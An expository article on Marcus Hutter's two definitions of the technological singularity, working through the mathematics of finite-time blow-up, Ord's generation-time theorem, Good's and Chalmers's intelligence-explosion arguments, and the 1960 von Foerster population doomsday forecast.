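# Two Definitions of the Singularity: Infinite Change in Finite Time and Infinite Intelligence in Finite Time

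## Two definitions and where they came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence, starts to improve itself so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving sensible values, often because the quantity it describes becomes infinite. Most people who write about the technological singularity mean a very fast change or a future they cannot foresee, rather than anything infinite. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, took the mathematical meaning literally.

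In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) gave two definitions in a list of terms. He defined a singularity as an "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time" and an intelligence singularity as "infinite intelligence in finite time".

The definition of a singularity applies to any measurable quantity, such as the number of people, dollars, calculations per second or a test score. The quantity must grow past every finite number before a fixed date. An intelligence singularity also requires a scale on which intelligence can increase without limit.

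A forecast that a mind will become infinitely intelligent may not mean anything until we say what is being measured. Compare a formula, fitted to the world's population, that gives an infinite number of people in some future year. The forecast is false, but we can understand it because it counts people, and whole numbers have no upper limit. Intelligence is harder to measure this way. The share of exam questions a mind gets right can't exceed 100%. The number of questions it answers in an hour can grow without limit, but a machine could score highly by doing easy sums very quickly, which is not what most people mean by genius.

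### Fast growth and infinite growth

Many quantities grow quickly without ever becoming infinite. The easiest way to distinguish them from quantities that do become infinite is to look at how long they take to double. Suppose three quantities each take ten years to double for the first time.

| Kind of growth | Successive doubling times | Time to 3 doublings | Time to 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
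| Linear | 10, 20, 40 years, and so on | 70 years | 10,230 years |
| Exponential | 10, 10, 10 years, and so on | 30 years | 100 years |
| Hyperbolic | 10, 5, 2½ years, and so on | 17½ years | about a week short of 20 years |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Moore's law, an observation about computer chips, follows this pattern, and Hutter took from it a doubling of computing power every year and a half. A quantity that grows exponentially remains finite on every date, however long the growth continues.

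In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes ten years, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Ten minutes before the end, the quantity is about a million times its starting value, with infinitely many doublings still to come. Hyperbolic growth is therefore a singularity in Hutter's sense, unlike exponential growth, whose doubling time stays constant however steep the curve looks.

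A quantity that keeps doubling becomes infinite in finite time only if its doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third three and a third, and the nth 10/n, the quantity grows faster than any exponential. But the total time still increases without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. The hundredth doubling ends after about 52 years, and the quantity is still finite then and at every later date.

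### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's machine

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a long obituary of Ulam's friend, the mathematician who helped found game theory and the theory of computing. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them.

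These words are Ulam's, though later writers often attribute them to von Neumann, as *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) does. The memoir puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence, but this sentence has none. Nor did an editor add it late, since the papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include the draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, which contains the same sentence. Nobody can now tell which of the two friends first said "singularity" in the conversation.

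Ulam's sentence doesn't describe anything becoming infinite. He names no quantity or date, and writes only that history "gives the appearance" of approaching such a point. In complex analysis, a point where a function simply climbs to infinity is called a pole. Near an essential singularity, the function instead comes arbitrarily close to every value. If Ulam meant "essential singularity" technically, it fits a future that nobody can predict better than one in which some number becomes infinite. He may well have meant it as a mathematician's figure of speech. A page later, he is plainly being playful when he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from his knowledge of history as "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis.

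The other source is the "intelligence explosion" of Irving John Good, a British statistician. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) had already predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one.

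Good argued that machines would design ever better machines, but he did not say how long each round of design would take or how much better each machine would be than its designer. Without those two figures, nobody can work out whether the series ever reaches infinity. The figures he did give are finite. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. He also cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". In his conclusions, Good called the intelligence explosion more likely than not within the twentieth century, and again did not mention infinity. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 essay defending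 the idea, similarly observes that Good's notion had more to do with how the explosion begins than with how far or how fast it runs.

### An explosion of something undefined

Academic philosophers paid little attention to Good's paragraph until David Chalmers took it up in *The Singularity* (2010). He recast it as a chain of premises: there will be human-level AI; soon afterwards, there will be AI above the most intelligent human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

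The chain works only if intelligence is one thing and can be compared between a person and a machine. Many researchers doubt both, as Chalmers knew, so he offered a version that doesn't rely on the idea of intelligence. It has three conditions. First, there is some capacity, G, such that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at making systems with more G. Second, people can build a system with more G than they have themselves. Third, there is a capacity people care about, H, that rises when G rises enough. Then, if nothing intervenes, G explodes and H rises with it. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning.

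The blog Rationally Speaking (2009), whose author had raised the point in the question session after a talk by Chalmers, objected that he had not specified G, the capacities behind it, or the mathematical function relating them. The objection is fair, but it may not matter much for Chalmers's purpose. If machines became vastly better at programming and science within a few years, the world would change whether or not anybody called it intelligence. The omission becomes serious only when someone wants to measure G. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He had to limit the argument to measures that match people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. A claim that intelligence becomes infinite depends far more on the choice of measure.

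Hutter agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's article, and his reply appeared in the same journal as one of 26 commentaries. But he wrote that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a definition of intelligence. Chalmers argues that there is something like intelligence, that many abilities go along with it, that those abilities might explode, and that intelligence might therefore explode too. Hutter thought this was mostly right but not enough, because it doesn't explain what a society of vastly intelligent beings would be like or how anyone would know that the explosion was under way. Suppose people watching a hyper-advanced simulated world from outside see only random noise, while everything inside it speeds up together, so that its inhabitants feel no change. If neither group experiences an intelligence explosion, has there been one?

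In *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson judged Hutter's commentary the best of those other than his own. He singled out Hutter's doubt about whether anything can be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to just thinking faster.

### Explosion means fast, singularity means infinite

Hutter needed stricter terms for his question than Good or Chalmers had used. He defines an intelligence explosion as "rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond human level". An explosion can level off at some finite height, but an intelligence singularity cannot. He makes a similar distinction for computing power, where a speed explosion is a rapid increase in computational resources and a speed singularity is an infinite one.

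So if a machine went from human ability to a thousand times human ability in a week, on some agreed scale, and then stopped because it had run out of chips, it would have gone through an intelligence explosion but no singularity of any kind. An intelligence singularity would have to include an intelligence explosion, since intelligence can't reach infinity by a fixed date without at some point rising very fast. Evidence for an explosion is therefore weak evidence for a singularity, and an argument that infinity is impossible doesn't rule out an explosion.

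Two further terms distinguish observers. An insider is a software mind that takes part in the singularity, and an outsider is a biological human whom nothing has sped up. The distinction matters because the definition of a singularity requires an "observable" quantity and a "finite time", and insiders and outsiders may disagree about both. If the computers running a simulated world speed up hyperbolically, its minds and surroundings accelerate together. On an outsider's clock, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last and the whole process ends by a fixed date, while an insider experiences life at its usual pace and has an endless future. Hutter notes that an insider who could see the real world would watch it slow down and finally stop. An outsider might record events in the simulation and replay them in slow motion, but would fall further and further behind until the recording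 equipment failed too.

Chalmers was less worried in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He granted that outsiders would probably not observe the whole process, but he expected them to notice some of it, if only from its effects on the world around them. Insiders would probably notice too, because they could compare themselves with things in their world that had not sped up, and because better algorithms would change how they think as well as how fast. He was content to stipulate where greater speed ends and greater intelligence begins. That is reasonable for explosions, but it helps less with an intelligence singularity, where the choice of what to count could determine whether anything becomes infinite.

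Hutter does not always keep to his own list. His opening sentence describes the technological singularity as self-accelerating advances that cause "infinite progress in finite time", and progress, unlike population, has no particular unit. He later says that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but that turning the whole planet into the best computer physics allows would be a reasonable approximation. If engineering problems stopped the process well short of that, the result might be only what he calls a phase transition, like those Hanson found in economic history. By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution, and the next era might bring a doubling every month or even every week. Growth within each era is exponential, so it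 stays finite in any finite time.

By the conclusion, Hutter no longer keeps "explosion" and "singularity" distinct. He predicts that this century may see "a technological explosion of a degree deserving the name singularity", which makes a singularity a very large explosion. Yet in the scenario he goes on to call the default, computing resources grow hyperbolically, which is the strict meaning. The two usages are compatible if the definitions describe where the curve is heading and the prediction describes how far along it the world might get before growth breaks down, though Hutter never quite says this. Even so, the loose usage invites a misunderstanding. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, had already complained in 2010 that the name leads people to assume a mathematical infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That objection doesn't apply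 to Hutter's prediction for this century, because a technological explosion can deserve the name in his looser sense and stay finite.

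## Infinite change in finite time as a mathematical condition

Hutter's phrase "infinite change" has at least three mathematical readings. A quantity might become infinitely large, change infinitely fast at some instant, or cover an infinite total distance while staying within bounds. The same quantity can satisfy one reading but not another.

### Three readings of infinite change

The quantity 1/(1 − t), where t is time, becomes infinite in finite time. It starts at 1 when t = 0, reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and grows past any finite number as t approaches 1.

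The quantity 1 − √(1 − t) rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1. Its slope, 1/(2√(1 − t)), grows without limit as t approaches 1, so the rate of change becomes infinite even though the total change is only 1.

The quantity sin(1/(1 − t)) oscillates between −1 and 1, and each oscillation takes less time than the last. It completes nearly 16 oscillations by t = 0.99, about 159 by t = 0.999, and infinitely many before t = 1. Its total movement, counting both up and down, is infinite, although it is never more than 2 from its starting value.

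| Reading | Formula | Value near t = 1 | Speed near t = 1 | Total distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite value | 1/(1 − t) | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Infinite |
| Infinite speed at a finite value | 1 − √(1 − t) | Approaches 1 | Grows without limit | 1 |
| Endless movement within bounds | sin(1/(1 − t)) | Never settles | Peaks grow without limit | Infinite |

In some models, a quantity's speed becomes infinite while its value remains finite. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, give the example of a quantity p that always equals e^(tp), where e is about 2.718. This is exponential growth with the quantity itself in place of the growth rate. p starts at 1, and its speed becomes infinite when p reaches e, at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. After that time, no real number satisfies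 the equation. Ide and Sornette, in *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, model a share price that trend-followers push along and value investors pull back. If the trend-followers respond steeply enough to recent price changes, the price almost always ends at a finite level while its speed becomes infinite.

Writers on the technological singularity nearly always mean infinite value. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "singularity" for a curve that exceeds every finite level before some fixed time. Ide and Sornette call an infinite number of doublings in a finite time the essence of a singularity, and a quantity that ends at a finite value, such as 1 or 2.718, can't double infinitely often. Sandberg's wording is an exception. His survey lists "infinite progress" among the meanings of the term and describes it as a rate of progress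 that goes to infinity, which 1 − √(1 − t) would satisfy. But in most of the growth models he puts under that heading, the quantity itself goes to infinity. Only infinite value also matches Hutter's other definition, infinite intelligence in finite time, because an infinitely fast change in a finite intelligence would not be an intelligence singularity.

The curve 1/(1 − t) has a pole, so it doesn't have the "essential singularity" of Ulam's sentence if we take those words technically. Multiplying the formula by (1 − t) removes the infinity and leaves the constant 1. Multiplying by a power of (1 − t) never removes an essential singularity. Of the three formulas in the table, only sin(1/(1 − t)) has an essential singularity, and it stays between −1 and 1 at all times before t = 1.

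### Any exponent above one

A quantity can reach infinity if its own size speeds up its growth. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how strong this feedback has to be in a short note on the singularity predicted by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starts from the equation

dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n), with x = 1 at t = 0.

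The left side is the speed at which x grows. If the exponent were exactly 1, the speed would be proportional to x and growth would be exponential. The term 1/n makes the feedback slightly stronger than in the exponential case, and a larger n brings the exponent closer to 1.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by x^(1 + 1/n) and integrate from the starting value of 1. This gives n(1 − x^(−1/n)) = t, which rearranges to

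x = (n/(n − t))^n.

The denominator reaches zero at t = n, so x becomes infinite then.

| n | Exponent | x at t = 0.5 | x at t = 5 | x at t = 9 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | – | – | t = 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.67 | 1,024 | 10 billion | t = 10 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.65 | 169 | about 12,500 | t = 100 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.65 | 148 | about 8,100 | never |

If the quantity initially grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year, one unit of t is 10 years, and the three singularities come after 10, 100 and 1,000 years.

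With n = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last. With n = 10 it takes about 93% as long, and with n = 100 about 99.3%. In the n = 100 case, the eleventh doubling is only 7% shorter than the first, so someone timing the doublings could easily mistake the curve for an exponential. As n grows, (n/(n − t))^n approaches the ordinary exponential e^t, and the date of the singularity goes to infinity. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity, but he now saw that any exponent even slightly above 1 produces one, "just far away".

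Ide and Sornette treat the same equation, with any exponent m above 1, as the standard form of a finite-time singularity. From a starting value p₀, the quantity becomes infinite at time 1/((m − 1)p₀^(m − 1)). Their paper mistakenly prints the factor m − 1 in the numerator. The error makes no difference when m is 2, but it would move Moravec's n = 100 singularity from t = 100 to t = 0.01.

The date depends heavily on how far the exponent lies above 1, which nobody knows precisely. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI software that improves AI software. It uses an illustrative exponent of 1.39, taken from the central estimates in a working paper by Alan Chan and others. If the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and quality becomes infinite after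 19 months. The paper then varies the exponent over a range that matches one published estimate of the uncertainty. The chance that the exponent exceeds 1 is 74%. If it does, a singularity is certain and the median wait is about 17 months, but the average wait is infinite because exponents very close to 1 put the singularity so far away.

### The blow-up condition

A power of x is only one way in which growth might depend on size. For the general case, let A be the quantity and f(A) the speed at which it grows when it has reached the size A, so that dA/dt = f(A). Ord derives the test for a singularity by adding up travel times. A traveller who covers a short distance at a known speed takes a time equal to the distance divided by the speed. In the same way, A takes a time dA/f(A) to grow by the small amount dA. The time to climb from the starting value A₀ all the way to infinity is therefore

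∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the integral converges, and the integral's value is the time this takes. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and Li and colleagues use its older mathematical name, the Osgood condition.

For f(A) = A², a quantity that starts at 1 takes half a unit of time to reach 2, another quarter to reach 4 and another eighth to reach 8. The times for all the doublings add up to 1, which agrees with Moravec's solution for n = 1. For f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same 0.69 units, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time.

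The test also requires f(A) to be positive at every level of A above its starting value. If the growth speed drops to zero when A is 1,000, A can never exceed 1,000, however fast it was growing at 500.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) gives an earlier example of the condition. W is the world's knowledge and V is its computing power. Humans add to knowledge at a constant rate of 1 and computers add to it at a rate of V, so dW/dt = 1 + V. If the number of computers and the power of each one both grow in proportion to knowledge, then V = W². Knowledge then follows the curve tan(t), and the time it takes to grow from zero to infinity is the integral of 1/(1 + W²) over that range, which is π/2, or about 1.57. If V = W instead, growth is only exponential. Moravec noted that the singularity must first appear somewhere between V = W and V = W², where he would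 have expected tame behaviour, but he found the intermediate cases hard to analyse.

A quantity can meet the blow-up condition and still stay small until just before it becomes infinite. In another equation from the same note, dW/dt = e^W, computers produce all new knowledge (W), and each addition to it multiplies their speed. If W starts at 0, it becomes infinite at t = 1, but a millionth of a time unit earlier it is only 13.8.

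### Between exponential and singular growth

With powers of A, growth is either singular or at most exponential. Logarithms can produce growth in between, which is faster than any exponential but doesn't become infinite in finite time. The earlier example, whose nth doubling took 10/n years, grows this way.

If dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm, A grows super-exponentially but never becomes infinite in finite time. Its relative growth rate, f(A)/A, is log A, which rises without limit as A grows, so A overtakes every exponential. The rate of change of log A is (dA/dt)/A, which equals log A. So log A grows exponentially and stays finite at every date, and therefore A does too.

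Squaring the logarithm, so that dA/dt = A(log A)², makes A become infinite in finite time. Dividing both sides by A gives d(log A)/dt = (log A)², which is Moravec's equation with n = 1, so log A grows hyperbolically and A diverges at the same time. In the table, each quantity starts at A = e, where log A = 1.

| Growth speed f(A) | log A at time t | A at time t | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + t | e^(1 + t) | never |
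| A log A | e^t | e^(e^t) | never |
| A(log A)² | 1/(1 − t) | e^(1/(1 − t)) | t = 1 |
| A² | 1 − log(1 − et) | e/(1 − et) | t = 1/e, about 0.37 |

A growth rate of A log A produces double-exponential growth. The quantity has 65 digits by t = 5 and more than 9,500 by t = 10. Though it keeps growing, it is finite at every date.

The solution e^(1/(1 − t)), by contrast, becomes infinite at t = 1 and has an essential singularity there. So a growth curve can satisfy both Hutter's definition and the technical sense of Ulam's phrase, although the hyperbola satisfies only Hutter's.

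Moravec found the border between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches a singularity by trying successive equations, adding 1 to each logarithm so that growth could start from x = 1. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date, and another nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity again. He wondered what would happen if the nesting continued forever, and imagined a function barely faster than linear yet only infinitesimally short of triggering a singularity.

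This border is far from anything measurable. A^1.01 overtakes A(log A)² for good only when A is beyond 10^600. Starting from A = e, growth at the rate A^1.01 takes about 99 units of time to reach infinity, while growth at the rate A(log A)² takes one. Knowing which function is eventually larger therefore helps very little in predicting which process will be faster over any range that people could observe.

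Real quantities may not grow like A log A. Economists already regard exactly exponential growth as a knife-edge case, because an exponent has little reason to be exactly 1, and the zone just above it looks narrower still. Ord thinks the form is plausible when the two factors have different causes. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity rises in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another's work, their combined effect is A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also preferred this form. Ord concedes that duplicated effort, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of the zone. The zone would be a minor exception if his analysis covered only differential equations, but it goes further.

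### When improvement comes in steps

A differential equation assumes that every gain, however small, immediately speeds up the next one. In AI research, a person or system must design, train and deploy a better model before it can contribute to its successor. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. When they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough for a smooth curve to describe well. By contrast, a round of AI development can take months or years.

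A process that advances in time steps of fixed length cannot reach a singularity, because only finitely many steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, the equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, reaches infinity in one unit of time. A loop that starts from the same value and adds A² to A once per unit of time has only reached 2 by then. Its next four values are 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442.

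For a singularity, the rounds themselves must get shorter. Ord calls the time that one round takes the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round, and ΔAₙ the amount by which that round raises A. His Singularity Theorem states that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum of all the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on, converges to a finite number.
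- The sum of all the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ and so on, grows without limit.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains make a finite total. If the gains add up to a finite number, A stays below a fixed ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date and raise A past every finite level. Good specified neither sum in his account of machines designing better machines.

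A loop can meet both conditions with very modest gains. For example, the first round could take a year and each later round half as long as the one before, with every round adding one point to A. The times add up to two years and the points to infinity, so A becomes infinite after exactly two years. One second before that, A has gained only 25 points. In Ord's even less promising example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds just 1/n, yet A still reaches infinity after about 100 units of time.

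Another of Ord's examples is a loop in which each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the first four rounds take A to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. Suppose the first round lasts a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit into any finite time. The loop completes about 12,000 rounds in its first ten years and about 270 million in its first twenty. A is finite after each round, so there is never a singularity.

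Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. A curve gets steeper when it rises more per step or when its steps get shorter, but only shorter steps can make it vertical in finite time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero, so he regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal outcome of a feedback loop.

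The model of Li and colleagues is evidence that singularities are not just an illusion of smooth equations, as his result might suggest. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time, at random moments, and multiply capability by varying amounts. A singularity is still certain whenever the exponent is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only its date. The singularity occurs because the average wait for the next improvement shrinks as capability rises, fast enough for the waits to have a finite sum. The same assumption is implicit in a power law with an exponent above 1, where each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took.

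Li and colleagues also tried a version in which each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it can help with further research. The singularity then disappears for any exponent. If deployment takes three months, the systems at work during any three-month period all existed before it began, so growth over that period is finite. With their illustrative figures, capability grows as a double exponential, with its logarithm doubling about every six months. The proof requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, so it doesn't cover a process in which some improvements take effect at once.

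### Rising growth rates

Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. Growth is accelerating, and under the power-law equation such acceleration would imply a singularity. Ord points out that if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. This is faster than any exponential, but the measure remains finite at every date. It doubles for the hundredth time after about three years and for the thousandth after nearly ten.

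Doubling times can keep halving without producing a singularity. A loop whose rounds always last a year could multiply A by 2 in the first year, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. Its average doubling time would fall from twelve months to six, then three, then one and a half. A hyperbola has the same sequence of doubling times but doubles only once at each. The loop doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so it still spends a full year at each doubling time. Ord therefore wants AI companies to report their generation times, and warns against using doubling times instead.

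A deeper obstacle is that the blow-up condition concerns every level of A up to infinity, while any set of measurements covers a finite range. If the growth speed is A until A reaches a billion, and A² divided by a billion from then on, a quantity that starts at 1 grows exponentially for about thirty doublings, over 20.7 units of time, and becomes infinite one unit later. If the speed is instead A² up to a billion and proportional to A above it, the quantity follows an exact hyperbola for about thirty doublings but never reaches a singularity. Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity. He would also want to know how the exponent has been changing and how far generation times can fall.

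Even detecting the acceleration takes many observations. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish steady exponential progress from one particular accelerating alternative. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed that the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting rate and the exact strength of the possible acceleration. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, the observer needs about 3.19 divided by ℓ^(2/3) improvements, where ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the next. With their exponent of 1.39 and improvements of 5% each, that is about 45 improvements. By then, capability has risen ninefold and a little over 40% of the expected wait for the singularity remains. If each improvement doubles capability, less than 9% of the wait remains after nine improvements. An observer who knows only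 that the acceleration is greater than zero has no reliable test of this kind, since the acceleration could be too slight to notice in any fixed number of steps. The alternative in their test is a power law that leads to a singularity, so their calculation doesn't address how to distinguish that power law from growth like A log A, which also accelerates but never becomes infinite.

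## Population and economic output that reach infinity on paper

A formula published in 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The forecast describes a singularity in Hutter's first sense.

### The 1960 forecast

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual way of modelling animal populations. In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The three authors, who worked in an electrical engineering department, argued that people are different because they communicate. As more people join together, humanity comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. So they let the growth rate rise with population, in proportion to N^(1/k), where N is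 the population and k is a constant. This gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

which is Moravec's equation with different letters. Its solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, and N becomes infinite at the date t₀.

To find the constants, they gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, left out any that looked like copies of one another, and fitted the curve by least squares. The fit gave K as 179 billion, k as 0.990 and t₀ as 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The formula typically missed the data by about 7%. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, and with a margin of several years the exact day can only have been a joke.

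Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. One day before that date, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, each with about 2.2 square metres of land. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. The curve also fails for the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

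### How population left the curve

The table compares the formula with estimates of the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the forecast looked too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, noted that population was still above the forecast in 1994, about halfway between the forecast's publication and its predicted doomsday. By 1999, population was well below the forecast.

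The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. On the 1960 curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, which gives under 1.8% in 1970 and about 13% in 2019. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% around 1970, which is why population exceeded the formula's prediction. By 2019 the rate had fallen to about 1%.

The population growth rate fell because people had fewer children. The world average dropped from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He follows the economist Oded Galor's explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism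 that would hold the average family to a little above two children. The average has since come close to that without any single mechanism controlling it.

The 1960 paper said only that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) point out in *The singularity as a phase transition* that the 1960 paper never claimed the number of people would actually become infinite. The arithmetic was correct, but population stopped growing that way about ten years after that paper was published.

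### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) explains why population followed a hyperbola for so long by combining two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until it reaches the limit of what people can produce, so technology determines its size. The second is that ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once. Every farmer who hears of a plough's design can use it, even though each plough can work only one field at a time. A larger population has more inventors, and each invention benefits everyone.

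Johansen and Sornette write out a simple version of the model. Let L be the population, A the level of technology and Y total output. Output per person stays at a fixed subsistence level ȳ, so Y = ȳL. Output also depends on technology and labour:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1 − α), with α between 0 and 1.

Because α is above 0, doubling the number of workers less than doubles output, as when more farmers share the same land. Setting the two expressions for Y equal and solving for L shows that population is proportional to A^((1 − α)/α). If α is one third, doubling technology allows the population to quadruple.

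Technology in turn grows in proportion to the number of people and to the technology they already have:

dA/dt = BLA.

Its growth rate is therefore BL. Since L is a fixed power of A, the growth rate of population is (1 − α)/α times as large, which gives

dL/dt = ((1 − α)/α)BL².

This is growth with an exponent of exactly 2, so population follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite in finite time. Von Foerster and colleagues had found an exponent of 2.01 from their data.

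Kremer tested the prediction that the population growth rate is proportional to the population, using estimates that go back a million years, and found that it held for most of history. Roodman reports that Kremer, using data up to 1960, estimated that the growth rate rises as the 1.22 power of population, where the model predicts a power of 1. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another before the age of exploration, such as those of Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and faster population growth. These cases are few, but they provide evidence for the mechanism that doesn't depend on fitting one curve to one series.

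The model's weak point is its assumption that people always live at subsistence. For most of history, better farming mainly produced more farmers, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of Roodman's work. In the last century or so, people have instead turned new technology into higher living standards and smaller families, which broke the link from new ideas to population growth.

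Kremer's equation also assumes that new ideas stay equally easy to find. A common alternative, which Ord sets out, is dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β). Here λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, β measures how much harder each idea makes the next one to find, and δ is a constant. If population still follows technology as Malthus thought, substituting for L gives a singularity whenever λ(1 − α)/α is greater than β. With α at one third and no duplication (λ = 1), this holds for any β below 2, so growth can still become infinite even if ideas get considerably harder to find. If population stays constant instead, technology grows more slowly than an exponential for any β above 0. Whether growth becomes infinite therefore depends much more on whether the number of researchers keeps increasing than on exactly how much harder ideas become to find.

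### Singular dates that keep moving

Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to three kinds of data: United Nations estimates of world population since the year 0, an estimate of world output over the same period, and six stock market indices, the longest of which is a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

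A plain power law fitted to the population data put the singularity in 2078. Adding oscillations that get faster as the date approaches, like those physicists see in some materials before they break, cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056. With only 18 data points, a curve with three more constants should fit better, so the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Repeating the fit without recent points changed the date a great deal, while removing early points made little difference.

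| Last year of population data | Year of infinite population |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 2056 |
| 1999 | 2062 |

Johansen and Sornette set aside the first of these results as out of line with the others. But across the results, thirty more years of data moved the predicted singularity 28 years later. If population were following the curve, new data would narrow the margin of error around a fixed date. Johansen and Sornette knew that growth had slowed since 1970, and interpreted this as the rounding-off that real systems show near a singularity. They may be right, but on that interpretation both a slowdown and an acceleration count as support for the theory.

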